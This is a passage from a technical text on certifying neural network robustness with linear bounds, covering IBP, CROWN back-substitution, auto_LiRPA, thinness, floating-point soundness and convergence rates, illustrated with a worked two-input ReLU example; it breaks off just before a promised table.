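### A network with two inputs

The network

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

has two hidden neurons. Take the box with centre $(0.5,0.25)$ and radius 0.25, so that $x_1\in[0.25,0.75]$ and $x_2\in[0,0.5]$. The pre-activations are

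$$z_1=x_1+x_2\in[0.25,1.25],\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2\in[-0.25,0.75].$$

The first neuron is always on, so both of its lines are $z_1$. The second is unstable. Its chord has slope $0.75/(0.75+0.25)=0.75$, and the parallel lines are

$$0.75z_2\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\ \le\ 0.75z_2+0.1875.$$

The output layer has weights $1$ and $-1$. For the upper map, the first neuron therefore takes its upper line and the second its lower line:

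$$N(x)\le(x_1+x_2)-0.75(x_1-x_2)=0.25x_1+1.75x_2.$$

For the lower map, the second neuron takes its upper line instead:

$$N(x)\ge(x_1+x_2)-0.75(x_1-x_2)-0.1875=0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.1875.$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the upper map is largest at $(0.75,0.5)$, where it equals 1.0625, and the lower map is smallest at $(0.25,0)$, where it equals $-0.125$.

The network computes $2x_2$ when $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ otherwise. Its true range on the box is therefore $[0,1]$, with the minimum at $x_2=0$ and the maximum at $x_2=0.5$ with $x_1\ge0.5$.

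If the outputs of layer $k-1$ lie between $\hat{l}$ and $\hat{u}$, then for an increasing activation function IBP computes

$$l^{(k)}=W^{(k)+}\hat{l}+W^{(k)-}\hat{u}+b^{(k)},\qquad u^{(k)}=W^{(k)+}\hat{u}+W^{(k)-}\hat{l}+b^{(k)}$$

and applies $\sigma$ to both ends. In the example the neurons' outputs lie in $[0.25,1.25]$ and $[0,0.75]$, and subtracting these intervals gives $[-0.5,1.25]$.

| Method | Output interval | Output width | Excess width |
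|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $[-0.5,1.25]$ | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Back-substitution with parallel lines | $[-0.125,1.0625]$ | 1.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Back-substitution with CROWN's lines | $[-0.125,1]$ | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| True range | $[0,1]$ | 1 | 0 |

IBP's lower end of $-0.5$ would require $x_1=0.25$ at the first neuron and $x_1=0.75$ at the second. Its upper end would require $x_1+x_2=1.25$ and an output of zero from the second neuron, but the sum reaches $1.25$ only at $(0.75,0.5)$, where the second neuron outputs $0.25$. Back-substitution adds the two neurons' coefficients of $x_1$, $1$ and $-0.75$, to get $0.25$ before it chooses a corner.

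IBP is a special case of back-substitution in which both lines of every neuron are horizontal, at heights $\sigma(l)$ and $\sigma(u)$. Step 2 then sets $A$ to zero, which removes the dependence on the input, so no terms can cancel.

Back-substitution is not always tighter than IBP. For the single ReLU on $[-1,3]$ discussed earlier, CROWN's lower line allows an output of $-1$, which IBP rules out. This matters in practice for networks trained with IBP bounds, where earlier researchers had found CROWN's bounds very loose. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the choice of lines and prove that back-substitution is never looser than IBP if the lines are suitable. For an unstable ReLU, the chord above and the constant 0 below are suitable, because on $[l,u]$ both lines stay within the range $[0,u]$ that IBP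 would use. One can also run both methods and keep the tighter bound at each end, since the intersection of two valid output intervals is valid.

### How loose intervals affect later layers

The example has only one hidden layer, so it does not show how an error in one interval affects the next layer. Suppose we add another ReLU, so the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(N(x))$. Since $N$ is never negative on the box, the extra neuron is always on and doesn't change the output. But the computed interval for its pre-activation is $[-0.125,1.0625]$, so the algorithm treats the neuron as unstable and bounds it with separate upper and lower lines. With parallel lines, the gap between the network's upper and lower maps grows from 0.1875 to 0.280.

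If the program takes the interval for $N$ from IBP instead, the neuron's lines have to cover $[-0.5,1.25]$, and the gap grows to 0.491. The proof guarantees that both pairs of maps are valid. The output interval changes less than the gap does, from $[-0.112,1.063]$ to $[-0.089,1.116]$, and its lower end improves slightly. Tighter intervals for the hidden layers usually help, but with a fixed rule for choosing lines, they don't always improve both ends of the final interval.

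### Cost and cheaper variants

In a network with $k$ layers of $M$ neurons each, step 3 multiplies two $M\times M$ matrices, which takes about $M^3$ operations. The backward pass from layer $j$ does this $j-1$ times. All the passes together require $k(k-1)/2$ matrix multiplications, so the total number of operations is of order $k^2M^3$. An ordinary evaluation of the network takes about $kM^2$ operations. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, computing the upper bounds alone takes as many operations as about 3,000 evaluations.

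This still takes little time compared with exact verification. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* reports a runtime of about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The exact verifier Reluplex could take several hours for a network with 300 neurons.

Memory is often the tighter limit, especially for convolutional networks. A convolution reuses a small set of weights across the whole image, but the matrix $A$ may need an entry for every pair of neurons with one in each of two layers. When Lyu and colleagues ran CROWN on a small four-layer convolutional network, it used more than 12 gigabytes of memory for a single colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

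Most of the computation goes into bounding the hidden layers. A classifier with ten classes has only ten outputs, so $A$ has ten rows in the last backward pass. The fastest way to keep some of CROWN's accuracy is therefore to compute all the hidden intervals with IBP and make one backward pass, from the output. Xu and colleagues call this IBP+Backward.

Forward mode avoids backward passes. It stores an affine lower and an affine upper bound in $x$ for every neuron and uses them to build the bounds for the next layer. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of layers, but forward mode loses some cancellation. Let $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ be the unstable neuron from the example, and let the next layer contain two identical neurons $p=q=\mathrm{ReLU}(h+1)$, which are always on. The output $p-q$ is zero. Back-substitution first adds the two coefficients of $h$, gets $1-1=0$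 and returns zero. Forward mode combines the upper bound for $p$ with the lower bound for $q$, so it returns $[-0.1875,0.1875]$. IBP returns an even wider interval, $[-0.75,0.75]$.

Lyu and colleagues also describe a compromise, a truncated version of CROWN that goes back at most $v$ layers and then inserts the affine bounds already stored for the layer it has reached. With $v=1$ this is forward mode. In the example with $p$ and $q$, $v=2$ is enough to recover the exact answer.

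Counting multiplications for a network with $n$ inputs and $K$ outputs gives the following comparison.

| Method | Source of the hidden intervals | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | $kM^2$ |
| IBP+Backward | IBP | $kKM^2$ |
| Forward mode | Affine bounds from the previous layer | $knM^2$ |
| Forward+Backward | Forward mode | $k(n+K)M^2$ |
| CROWN | A backward pass for every layer | $k^2M^3$ |

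Forward mode suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. IBP+Backward suits image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs and few outputs, provided that the IBP intervals are not too loose. The intervals are often too loose on networks that were not trained for robustness. Xu and colleagues tested one such network, a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, allowing at most one word to be replaced by a synonym. They certified 0.6 percent of test sentences with IBP, 60.6 percent with forward mode and 65.0 percent with Forward+Backward. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, none of the three methods reached 1 percent.

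### Software for general architectures

The algorithm above assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Many networks are built differently. For example, a residual network adds a layer's input to its output, and a Transformer multiplies computed quantities together. Until 2020, researchers worked out the bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when programmers derived gradients by hand.

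Their open-source library, auto_LiRPA (short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), automatically derives the bounds for a model written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It represents the model as a graph whose nodes are inputs, weights and operations. Each type of operation, such as a ReLU or a matrix multiplication, has a rule that bounds the node's output by affine functions of the nodes that feed it. The backward pass starts at the output node with the identity matrix as its coefficient, then applies these rules to pass coefficients back to earlier nodes.

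If a node feeds several others, it receives a coefficient from each. The library adds these coefficients and processes the node only after all have arrived. In the example with $p$ and $q$, the neuron $h$ receives $1$ from one and $-1$ from the other. Processing each coefficient on arrival would use the upper line of $h$ for $1$ and its lower line for $-1$, making the bounds as loose as in forward mode. Xu and colleagues prove that their procedure ends with coefficients only on inputs and weights, and that the resulting bounds are valid.

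The library treats weights as nodes like any others, so it can also bound how much a network's loss changes when its weights move within a given distance. Because the bounds are differentiable, a training program can adjust the weights to tighten them. To reduce the time and memory needed for classifiers with many classes, Xu and colleagues treat the training loss as the output node. A backward pass then starts from one number instead of one per class, and training takes roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training. Without this change, training on a set of images with 200 classes ran out of memory for all four architectures they tried. The 2020 release supported forward mode, full backward mode and the two hybrids, and the experiments covered residual-type image networks, LSTMs and Transformers.

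### From a margin to a robustness certificate

A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for every class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be its choice at the centre $x_0$ of the box. The choice stays the same on the whole box if the margin

$$m_t(x)=f_c(x)-f_t(x)$$

is positive for every other class $t$ and every $x$ in the box. The minimum of the margin is as hard to compute as any other exact range, but a lower bound is sufficient. If the lower bound for every $t$ is positive, so is every true minimum, and no input in the box can change the label. This is a robustness certificate.

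The margin is the output of a network with the same hidden layers but a different last layer, whose weights are the difference between rows $c$ and $t$ of the original weight matrix and whose bias is $b_c-b_t$. The final backward pass can therefore start from this difference and bound the margin directly. Zhong and colleagues use the same method for any set of linear conditions on the outputs, such as a requirement that a steering angle stay below 20.

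One could also bound each score separately and check whether the lower bound for $c$ exceeds the upper bound for every other class. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) does this with IBP, because the check must be fast enough to run during training. But the lower bound for $c$ and the upper bound for another class may come from different inputs, so this check can fail when the direct bound succeeds.

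In the two-input network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can be read as the scores of two classes, with $N$ as the margin between them. At radius 0.25 the lower bound on the margin is $-0.125$, which does not certify the label, and the two scores tie at $(0.25,0)$. At radius 0.2 the first score is at least 0.35 and the second is at most 0.65, so bounding them separately does not show which is larger. The lower bound on the margin, computed with parallel lines, is 0.025, which certifies the label on the whole box.

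CROWN finds the largest radius it can certify by binary search, increasing the radius when a check succeeds and decreasing it when a check fails. Solving for the radius directly is difficult because every line in the network changes with it. Each successful check is a proof for that radius, so stopping early can only make the result smaller than necessary. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. In the example, the search would approach 0.208 with parallel lines and 0.125 with IBP, while the true limit is 0.25.

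The input box can also cover changes that affect many pixels together, such as rotation or scaling. Yang and colleagues certify classifiers against such changes. For a range of rotation angles, they compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and use these as the input box. A wide range would give a box too large for useful bounds, so they divide the angles into smaller ranges and certify each separately. If every check succeeds, the label stays the same for every angle in the original range.

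## Why the bounds are exact at a single point, and when they are not

A box of width zero contains a single input $x_0$, and on such a box both affine maps from back-substitution return the network's exact output, $f(x_0)$. This property is called thinness. It holds for every network covered so far, provided that the program computes new lines for that box.

### Proof of thinness

The proof needs only one fact about the lines: when $l=u$, both pass through the point $(l,\sigma(l))$.

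A single-point interval cannot contain both negative and positive values, so no ReLU neuron is unstable. The lower and upper lines are both the constant 0 if $l<0$ and both $z$ if $l>0$. If $l=0$, a program may treat the neuron as off or on, since both 0 and $z$ equal 0 at that point. For a smooth activation, both lines become the tangent $\sigma(l)+\sigma'(l)(z-l)$, which equals $\sigma(l)$ at $z=l$.

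The rest is an induction over the layers. The claim is that the computed interval for $z^{(k)}$ contains only the true pre-activation at $x_0$. In the first layer this holds because $z^{(1)}$ is affine in the input and the box has only one corner. Now assume the claim for layers 1 to $k-1$. The backward pass from layer $k$ starts with an equation, $z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}a^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$. It then replaces each neuron's output by a line, and at the neuron's true pre-activation the line's value is that output. Both sides therefore remain equal at $x_0$. Replacing $z^{(\ell)}$ by $W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}$ changes nothing either, so at the input

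$$Ax_0+d=z^{(k)}(x_0).$$

The lower map satisfies the same equation, which proves the claim for layer $k$. At the output layer it gives

$$\underline{C}x_0+\underline{d}=f(x_0)=\overline{C}x_0+\overline{d}.\qquad\square$$

With smooth activations the two maps agree everywhere, because each neuron's upper and lower lines are the same tangent. Their common coefficient matrix is

$$W^{(L)}\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\sigma'(z^{(L-1)})\bigr)\,W^{(L-1)}\cdots\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\sigma'(z^{(1)})\bigr)\,W^{(1)},$$

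which by the chain rule is the derivative of the network at $x_0$. Back-substitution thus returns the tangent plane, which is guaranteed to be a bound only at $x_0$ itself.

At a ReLU kink, the coefficients depend on whether the program treats the neuron as on or off. In the two-input network $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the second neuron has pre-activation 0 at $(0.25,0.25)$. Treating it as off gives the map $x_1+x_2$, and treating it as on gives $2x_2$. Both maps equal 0.5 at that point.

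Davydov and colleagues require an inclusion function to be thin, and they require its output on a box to contain its output at every point in the box. Any valid, thin bounds meet both conditions, so affine bounds recomputed for each box also satisfy this stricter definition.

### Recomputed bounds and stored bounds

The proof above applies if the program reruns back-substitution for every box. A localized inclusion function instead reuses maps stored from a larger box. The lines bounding each activation function in those maps have to cover the larger pre-activation intervals, so they need not meet at the function's value for any particular input. The proof is therefore consistent with Jafarpour and colleagues' remark that the inclusion functions they obtain for learned components are "neither thin nor decomposition-based".

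In the two-input example, using parallel lines on the box with centre $(0.5,0.25)$ and radius 0.25 gives the upper bound $0.25x_1+1.75x_2$ and the lower bound $0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.1875$. At the centre, these bounds equal 0.5625 and 0.375, while the network outputs 0.5. The table shows what happens as the box shrinks around the centre.

| Radius | Stored maps | Recomputed maps | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
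| 0.25 | $[-0.125,1.063]$ | $[-0.125,1.063]$ | $[0,1]$ |
| 0.2 | $[-0.025,0.963]$ | $[0.025,0.947]$ | $[0.1,0.9]$ |
| 0.125 | $[0.125,0.813]$ | $[0.25,0.75]$ | $[0.25,0.75]$ |
| 0 | $[0.375,0.563]$ | $[0.5,0.5]$ | $[0.5,0.5]$ |

At radius 0.2, only the recomputed lower bound is positive, so only this bound certifies the label. Likewise, if the program splits a box into pieces but evaluates the stored maps on each piece, the gap of 0.1875 remains however small the pieces are.

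The gap is constant here because the two maps share their coefficients. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) assumes bounds of this form, with one matrix and two offsets. With CROWN's lines the coefficients differ, and the gap in the example is $0.1875-0.25(x_1-x_2)$, which is 0.125 at the centre and zero at the corner $(0.75,0)$. Stored maps can therefore be exact at some inputs, but they are not guaranteed to be exact at the input of interest.

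Evaluating a stored map takes one multiplication by a small matrix instead of a new run of back-substitution. Stored maps are also monotone, as Harapanahalli and colleagues note in their interval toolbox paper. With fixed coefficients, raising $\underline{x}$ or lowering $\overline{x}$ never decreases the lower bound $\underline{C}^{+}\underline{x}+\underline{C}^{-}\overline{x}+\underline{d}$ or increases the upper bound.

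### ReLU bounds that are exact on a whole box

At radius 0.125 the recomputed interval equals the true range, although the box is still 0.25 wide. The second neuron's pre-activation interval is now $[0,0.5]$, so both neurons are always on and both maps are $2x_2$. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) observes that a ReLU network's bounds lose accuracy only at unstable neurons. If the computed intervals show that every neuron is stable, the two affine maps equal the network throughout the box, and evaluating them at the worst corners gives the minimal output interval.

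If no neuron takes both signs on the box, the intervals from full back-substitution are enough to prove it. The first layer's intervals are exact. If its neurons are all stable, their lines add no error, so the second layer's intervals are exact as well, and so on to the output.

IBP intervals may be too loose to show that a neuron is stable. Suppose a further neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(N(x)-0.2)$ on the box of radius 0.125. Its true pre-activation range is $[0.05,0.55]$, which is entirely positive, so the neuron is stable. Back-substitution finds exactly this range. IBP bounds $N$ between 0 and 1, so it gives the neuron the interval $[-0.2,0.8]$ and treats it as unstable.

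Around any input where no pre-activation is exactly zero, there is a box of positive width on which every ReLU is stable, so the network is affine there and linear bounds can be exact. Smooth activations generally don't allow exact linear bounds on a box of positive width. In practice, the boxes on which a ReLU network is affine may be much smaller than the perturbations of interest. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable. In networks trained with IBP, most neurons were permanently off.

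### A smaller box can give a looser bound

Thinness does not imply monotonicity, even for a single neuron. Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with CROWN's rule for the lower line, which has slope 1 if $u\ge-l$ and slope 0 otherwise. This bound is thin, but it can get worse when the interval shrinks. On $[-2,1.9]$ the line has slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. On the smaller interval $[-1.8,1.9]$ the line has slope 1, and the lower bound is $-1.8$. Compared with slope 0, slope 1 reduces the area between the line and ReLU on this interval only from about 1.81 to 1.62, but it lowers the output bound by 1.8.

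The problem also occurs with parallel lines. For $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$, the lower lines for the two terms are $0.5x$ and $-0.5x$, which add up to 0, the true minimum. On $[-1,0.5]$ they are $\tfrac13x$ and $-\tfrac23x$. Their sum, $-\tfrac13x$, falls to $-\tfrac16$ at $x=0.5$, below the true minimum, which is still 0.

This explains the second half of the remark by Jafarpour and colleagues. A decomposition function $d(x,\hat{x})$ equals $f$ when its arguments coincide, increases with the first argument, and decreases with the second. Using $d(\underline{x},\overline{x})$ as the lower bound and $d(\overline{x},\underline{x})$ as the upper bound always gives a thin, monotone inclusion function. Stored maps are not thin and recomputed CROWN bounds are not monotone, so neither is decomposition-based.

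One remedy is to use a lower line of slope 0 for every unstable neuron. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu and colleagues prove that tighter lines never loosen CROWN's bounds. With the chord as the upper line, shrinking a pre-activation interval never loosens either line on the smaller interval, because the new chord lies on or below the old one, and the lower line either stays at 0 or, if the neuron becomes always on, rises to $z$. Smaller intervals in one layer therefore lead to smaller intervals in the next, and the final bounds are monotone. But Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's rule usually gave tighter bounds than the slope-0 rule on a normally trained classifier for handwritten digits.

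### Intersecting with IBP

Another remedy is to keep CROWN's rule and intersect its output interval $[\underline{F}_1,\overline{F}_1]$ with IBP's interval $[\underline{F}_2,\overline{F}_2]$:

$$\underline{F}=\max\{\underline{F}_1,\underline{F}_2\},\qquad \overline{F}=\min\{\overline{F}_1,\overline{F}_2\}.$$

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that this intersection is an inclusion function at least as tight as either of its parts. For the single ReLU, IBP gives $[0,1.9]$ on both intervals, so the lower bound no longer drops to $-1.8$.

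The intersection is not monotone in general, though. Adding two identical neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$ with output weights 1 and $-1$ leaves the function unchanged. Back-substitution cancels the two and returns the same lower bounds as before, 0 on $[-2,1.9]$ and $-1.8$ on $[-1.8,1.9]$. IBP cannot cancel them, and its lower bounds are $-3.9$ and $-3.7$. The lower bound of the intersection therefore still falls from 0 to $-1.8$ as the box shrinks. However, the intersection on a smaller box is always contained in IBP's output on the larger one, because IBP is monotone.

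A program that processes a sequence of shrinking boxes can keep its output intervals nested by intersecting each new one with the previous one, which is still valid on the smaller box. This does not define an inclusion function of the current box alone, because the result also depends on the earlier boxes.

IBP adds little computing time. On the digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for IBP and 0.25 seconds for CROWN. The larger drawback is that the maximum of an affine map and a constant is not affine, so an analysis that needs affine bounds must either keep both bounds or discard one. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes that IBP's bounds weaken exponentially with depth, so the benefit also shrinks in deep networks.

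Keeping the better of the two bounds can help a lot for networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues compared lower bounds on the margin over 100 test images for one such classifier of small colour photographs. IBP's bounds averaged 2.13, while those from IBP+Backward with CROWN's rule averaged $-12.0$. IBP+Backward also failed to certify 85.7 percent of images, compared with 70.1 percent for IBP. Keeping the better bound for each image would bring the average back to at least 2.13. With slope 0 for unstable neurons, IBP+Backward averaged 2.15, slightly better than IBP even without an intersection.

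### Limits of computer arithmetic

The proof of thinness assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, the first difficulty is the chord's slope,

$$\frac{\sigma(u)-\sigma(l)}{u-l},$$

which becomes $0/0$ when the interval shrinks to a point. A ReLU program avoids this by checking for stability first. It then divides only when $l<0<u$, and $u-l$ is the sum of two positive numbers, which a computer calculates accurately.

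For smooth activations, the trouble starts before the width reaches zero. Take the hyperbolic tangent on an interval of width $10^{-6}$ near $z=1$, where its slope is 0.42. In single precision, rounding the two function values can change their difference by up to $6\times10^{-8}$, so the computed slope can be wrong by 0.06. A safer method for very narrow intervals uses the tangent at the midpoint $m$. By Taylor's theorem,

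$$\bigl|\sigma(z)-\sigma(m)-\sigma'(m)(z-m)\bigr|\le\tfrac{M}{8}(u-l)^2\quad\text{for every } z\in[l,u],$$

where $M$ bounds $|\sigma''|$ on the interval. Shifting the tangent up and down by this amount gives two valid lines without any division, and they meet when $l=u$.

Rounding also affects the sums. In double precision, the representable numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so a computer with ordinary rounding evaluates $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right as 0 instead of 1. A verifier that rounds this way can return the interval $[0,0]$, which has zero width but does not contain the true value. Outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, gives $[0,2]$ instead. This keeps the bounds valid but gives up exactness at a point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that for sums of constants, interval evaluation with outward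 rounding always contains the real-number result. Some programs do not round outward. For example, the 2023 paper on the toolbox by Harapanahalli and colleagues defers the handling of floating-point error to a later version.

A valid bound remains valid when loosened, and certificate checkers can rely on this. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes checks of IBP and CROWN certificates. A certificate may give looser bounds than the checker computes, but the checker must not accept tighter ones unless it can prove them.

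Even a valid bound on the real-number output may exclude the number that the deployed network returns. If the verifier adds in the order $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$, every step is exact and the result is $[1,1]$. Code that adds the same numbers in the order $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ in double precision outputs 0. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever the deployed program may add in any order. They also show that CROWN has the same problem, because its calculation reduces to interval arithmetic for sums of constants. The order does vary in practice, and *TAO* (2025) lists this among the reasons why the same network can give different outputs on different runs.

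If the order of operations is fixed and known, a verifier can use the same order and precision, and outward rounding then ensures that the bounds contain the deployed network's output too. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound when the order varies at random. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does list verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution more generally. One approach translates the network into C and passes it to program verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic.

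## How fast the gap closes as the interval narrows

The convergence order measures how fast the error shrinks as the box narrows, for example whether halving the box's width halves the error or cuts it to a quarter. Thinness means only that the two affine maps meet when the box has width zero, but boxes in practice have positive width.

### Two kinds of convergence order

Write $\underline{g}(x)=\underline{C}x+\underline{d}$ and $\overline{g}(x)=\overline{C}x+\overline{d}$ for the affine maps computed on a box $X$, and $w(X)$ for the width of the box. The pointwise gap has convergence order $\alpha$ on a region if there is a constant $\tau$ with

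$$\max_{x\in X}\bigl(\overline{g}(x)-\underline{g}(x)\bigr)\le\tau\,w(X)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for every box } X \text{ in the region}.$$

The excess width has order $\beta$ if it satisfies the same kind of inequality with exponent $\beta$ and its own constant. Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxation via Separable Estimators*, call the property pointwise convergence for the gap and Hausdorff convergence for the excess width. They measure the distance from $f$ to each bound separately and use the length of the box's diagonal. Shao and Scott (2017), in *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables*, use the gap and the width, as above. The choice affects $\tau$ but not the order, because the larger of the two distances is between half the gap and the whole gap, and the diagonal of a box with $n$ inputs is between $w$ and $\sqrt{n}\,w$.

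The same $\tau$ must work for every box in the region, so the order describes the worst location. Any positive order implies thinness, because the right-hand side is zero when $w(X)=0$. Stored maps generally have no positive order, since their gap need not shrink with the inner box. The lines $1+2x$ and $1+2x+r^2$ around $(x+1)^2$ on $[-r,r]$ have a gap of $r^2 = w^2/4$, so their order is 2.

### A small gap implies a small excess width

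The excess width is at most $\overline{e}+\underline{e}$, where $\overline{e}$ and $\underline{e}$ are the largest values on the box of $\overline{g}(x)-f(x)$ and $f(x)-\underline{g}(x)$, respectively. This is sharper than the earlier bound of twice the largest gap.

To prove this, let $\eta$ be a point of the box where $\overline{g}$ is largest. Then

$$\max_{x\in X}\overline{g}(x)=f(\eta)+\bigl(\overline{g}(\eta)-f(\eta)\bigr)\le\max_{x\in X}f(x)+\overline{e}.$$

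The upper end of the output interval is therefore at most $\overline{e}$ too high. In the same way, the lower end is at most $\underline{e}$ too low, which gives the claim. $\square$

Neither $\overline{e}$ nor $\underline{e}$ exceeds the largest gap, so a gap of order $\alpha$ gives an excess width of order at least $\alpha$. In the two-input example with centre $(0.5,0.25)$ and radius 0.25, both distances are 0.1875. The lemma's upper bound on the excess width is 0.375, and the actual excess width is 0.1875.

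The converse fails, as the minimal interval showed.

### The gap is a sum over neurons

When the two lines that bound each neuron are parallel, the gap has an exact formula. Albool and Shoukry prove it for networks with polynomial activations, but their proof uses only the fact that the lines are parallel.

Let $s^{(\ell)}$ be the vector of these slopes in layer $\ell$, and let $\delta^{(\ell)}=\overline{t}^{(\ell)}-\underline{t}^{(\ell)}$ hold the vertical distances between the lines, called relaxation widths. Let $\Lambda^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix that multiplies $a^{(\ell)}$ during the last backward pass, so that

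$$\Lambda^{(L-1)}=W^{(L)},\qquad \Lambda^{(\ell-1)}=\Lambda^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{diag}(s^{(\ell)})\,W^{(\ell)}.$$

Then the gap is the same at every $x$ in the box:

$$\overline{g}(x)-\underline{g}(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}|\Lambda^{(\ell)}|\,\delta^{(\ell)}.$$

To prove this, recall that with parallel lines the upper and the lower map differ only in their constants. At layer $\ell$ the upper pass adds $\Lambda^{(\ell)+}\overline{t}^{(\ell)}+\Lambda^{(\ell)-}\underline{t}^{(\ell)}$, and the lower pass adds the same expression with the two intercepts exchanged. The difference is

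$$\bigl(\Lambda^{(\ell)+}-\Lambda^{(\ell)-}\bigr)\bigl(\overline{t}^{(\ell)}-\underline{t}^{(\ell)}\bigr)=|\Lambda^{(\ell)}|\,\delta^{(\ell)}.$$

The biases contribute equally to both maps and cancel. Summing over the layers gives the identity. $\square$

Each neuron's contribution to the gap is thus its relaxation width times the absolute value of its back-substituted coefficient, which measures how strongly the output depends on that neuron. An example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(N(x))$, the two-input network with an extra ReLU after its output. On the box of radius 0.25, the extra neuron has the pre-activation interval $[-0.125,1.0625]$, a slope of 0.895 and a relaxation width of 0.112. The unstable neuron in the first layer has a width of 0.1875 and now a coefficient of $-0.895$, so it contributes 0.168. The two contributions add up to the gap of 0.280 found earlier.

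The absolute values prevent the errors of different neurons from cancelling. For example, if two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and enter the output with weights 1 and $-1$, the output is always zero. On $[-1,1]$, back-substitution cancels the linear parts exactly, but it adds the two relaxation widths of 0.5 and returns the interval $[-0.5,0.5]$.

A similar decomposition holds when the upper and lower lines have different slopes, as in CROWN. Each step of the upper pass replaces a neuron's output with a line, which raises the bound by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient times the distance between the line and the activation function. Hence $\overline{g}(x)-f(x)$ is the sum of these products over all neurons, with each distance measured at the neuron's pre-activation for the input $x$. The lower map has its own coefficients and sum, so the gap can vary across the box.

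### Rates for whole networks

We need two more facts to derive a rate from the identity. Let $\|W\|$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $W$, and let $P_\ell=\|W^{(1)}\|\cdots\|W^{(\ell)}\|$. Assume that the slope of the activation function is always between 0 and 1, as it is for ReLU, softplus, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Assume also that the program intersects its hidden intervals with those of IBP.

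The pre-activation intervals in layer $\ell$ are then at most $P_\ell\,w$ wide, because each weight matrix widens the intervals by at most its norm and the activations do not widen them at all. The slopes of the relaxation lines are at most 1 as well, so the absolute values in any row of $\Lambda^{(\ell)}$ add up to at most $\|W^{(\ell+1)}\|\cdots\|W^{(L)}\|$. (Without the intersection, the intervals of a ReLU network with parallel lines can be wider by a factor of up to $(5/4)^{\ell-1}$, which changes the constants but not the order.)

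For ReLU, parallel lines are at most a quarter of the pre-activation interval's width apart. Each layer therefore contributes at most $P_L\,w/4$ to the gap, and

$$\overline{g}(x)-\underline{g}(x)\le\frac{L-1}{4}\,P_L\,w.$$

For a smooth activation, the distance is at most $c$ times the square of the interval's width. Shifted chords give $c=M/4$, where $M$ bounds the second derivative, and the chord and parallel tangent of a convex function give $c=M/8$. Layer $\ell$ now contributes at most $c\,P_L P_\ell\,w^2$, so

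$$\overline{g}(x)-\underline{g}(x)\le c\,P_L\,(P_1+\dots+P_{L-1})\,w^2.$$

The gap thus has order 2 for smooth activations and order at least 1 for ReLU, and by the lemma so does the excess width. CROWN's lines for ReLU increase the constant, because the lower line can be up to half the interval's width from the function, but the order is still at least 1.

IBP's output interval is at most $P_L\,w$ wide, so its gap and excess width have order 1 for any activation. Back-substitution raises the order for smooth networks, but for a ReLU network with a kink inside the box it can only improve the constant.

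The constants can grow quickly with depth. The next table evaluates both formulas for networks in which every weight matrix has norm 2. For softplus, $M=\tfrac14$ and $c=\tfrac1{32}$.

| Hidden layers | Gap bound, ReLU | Gap bound, softplus | Width below which softplus has the smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w$ | $0.25w^2$ | 4 |
| 2 | $4w$ | $1.5w^2$ | 2.7 |
| 4 | $32w$ | $30w^2$ | 1.07 |
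| 8 | $1024w$ | $8160w^2$ | 0.125 |

The softplus constant grows faster because it depends on the squares of the pre-activation widths, and those widths grow by a factor of 2 per layer. If every norm is 1, both constants grow only in proportion to the number of hidden layers. Norms in wide networks can easily exceed 2. For example, a neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 has a row sum of 10.

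These are worst-case guarantees, and actual gaps are usually smaller. The program multiplies signed matrices to get $\Lambda^{(\ell)}$, so contributions from different paths through the network can cancel before it takes absolute values. The product of norms does not account for this cancellation.

### Two regimes for ReLU

The two-input network $N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ shows why a single exponent describes ReLU networks poorly. The table gives the gap for boxes around two centres when the upper and lower lines are parallel. In the last column, softplus replaces both ReLUs.

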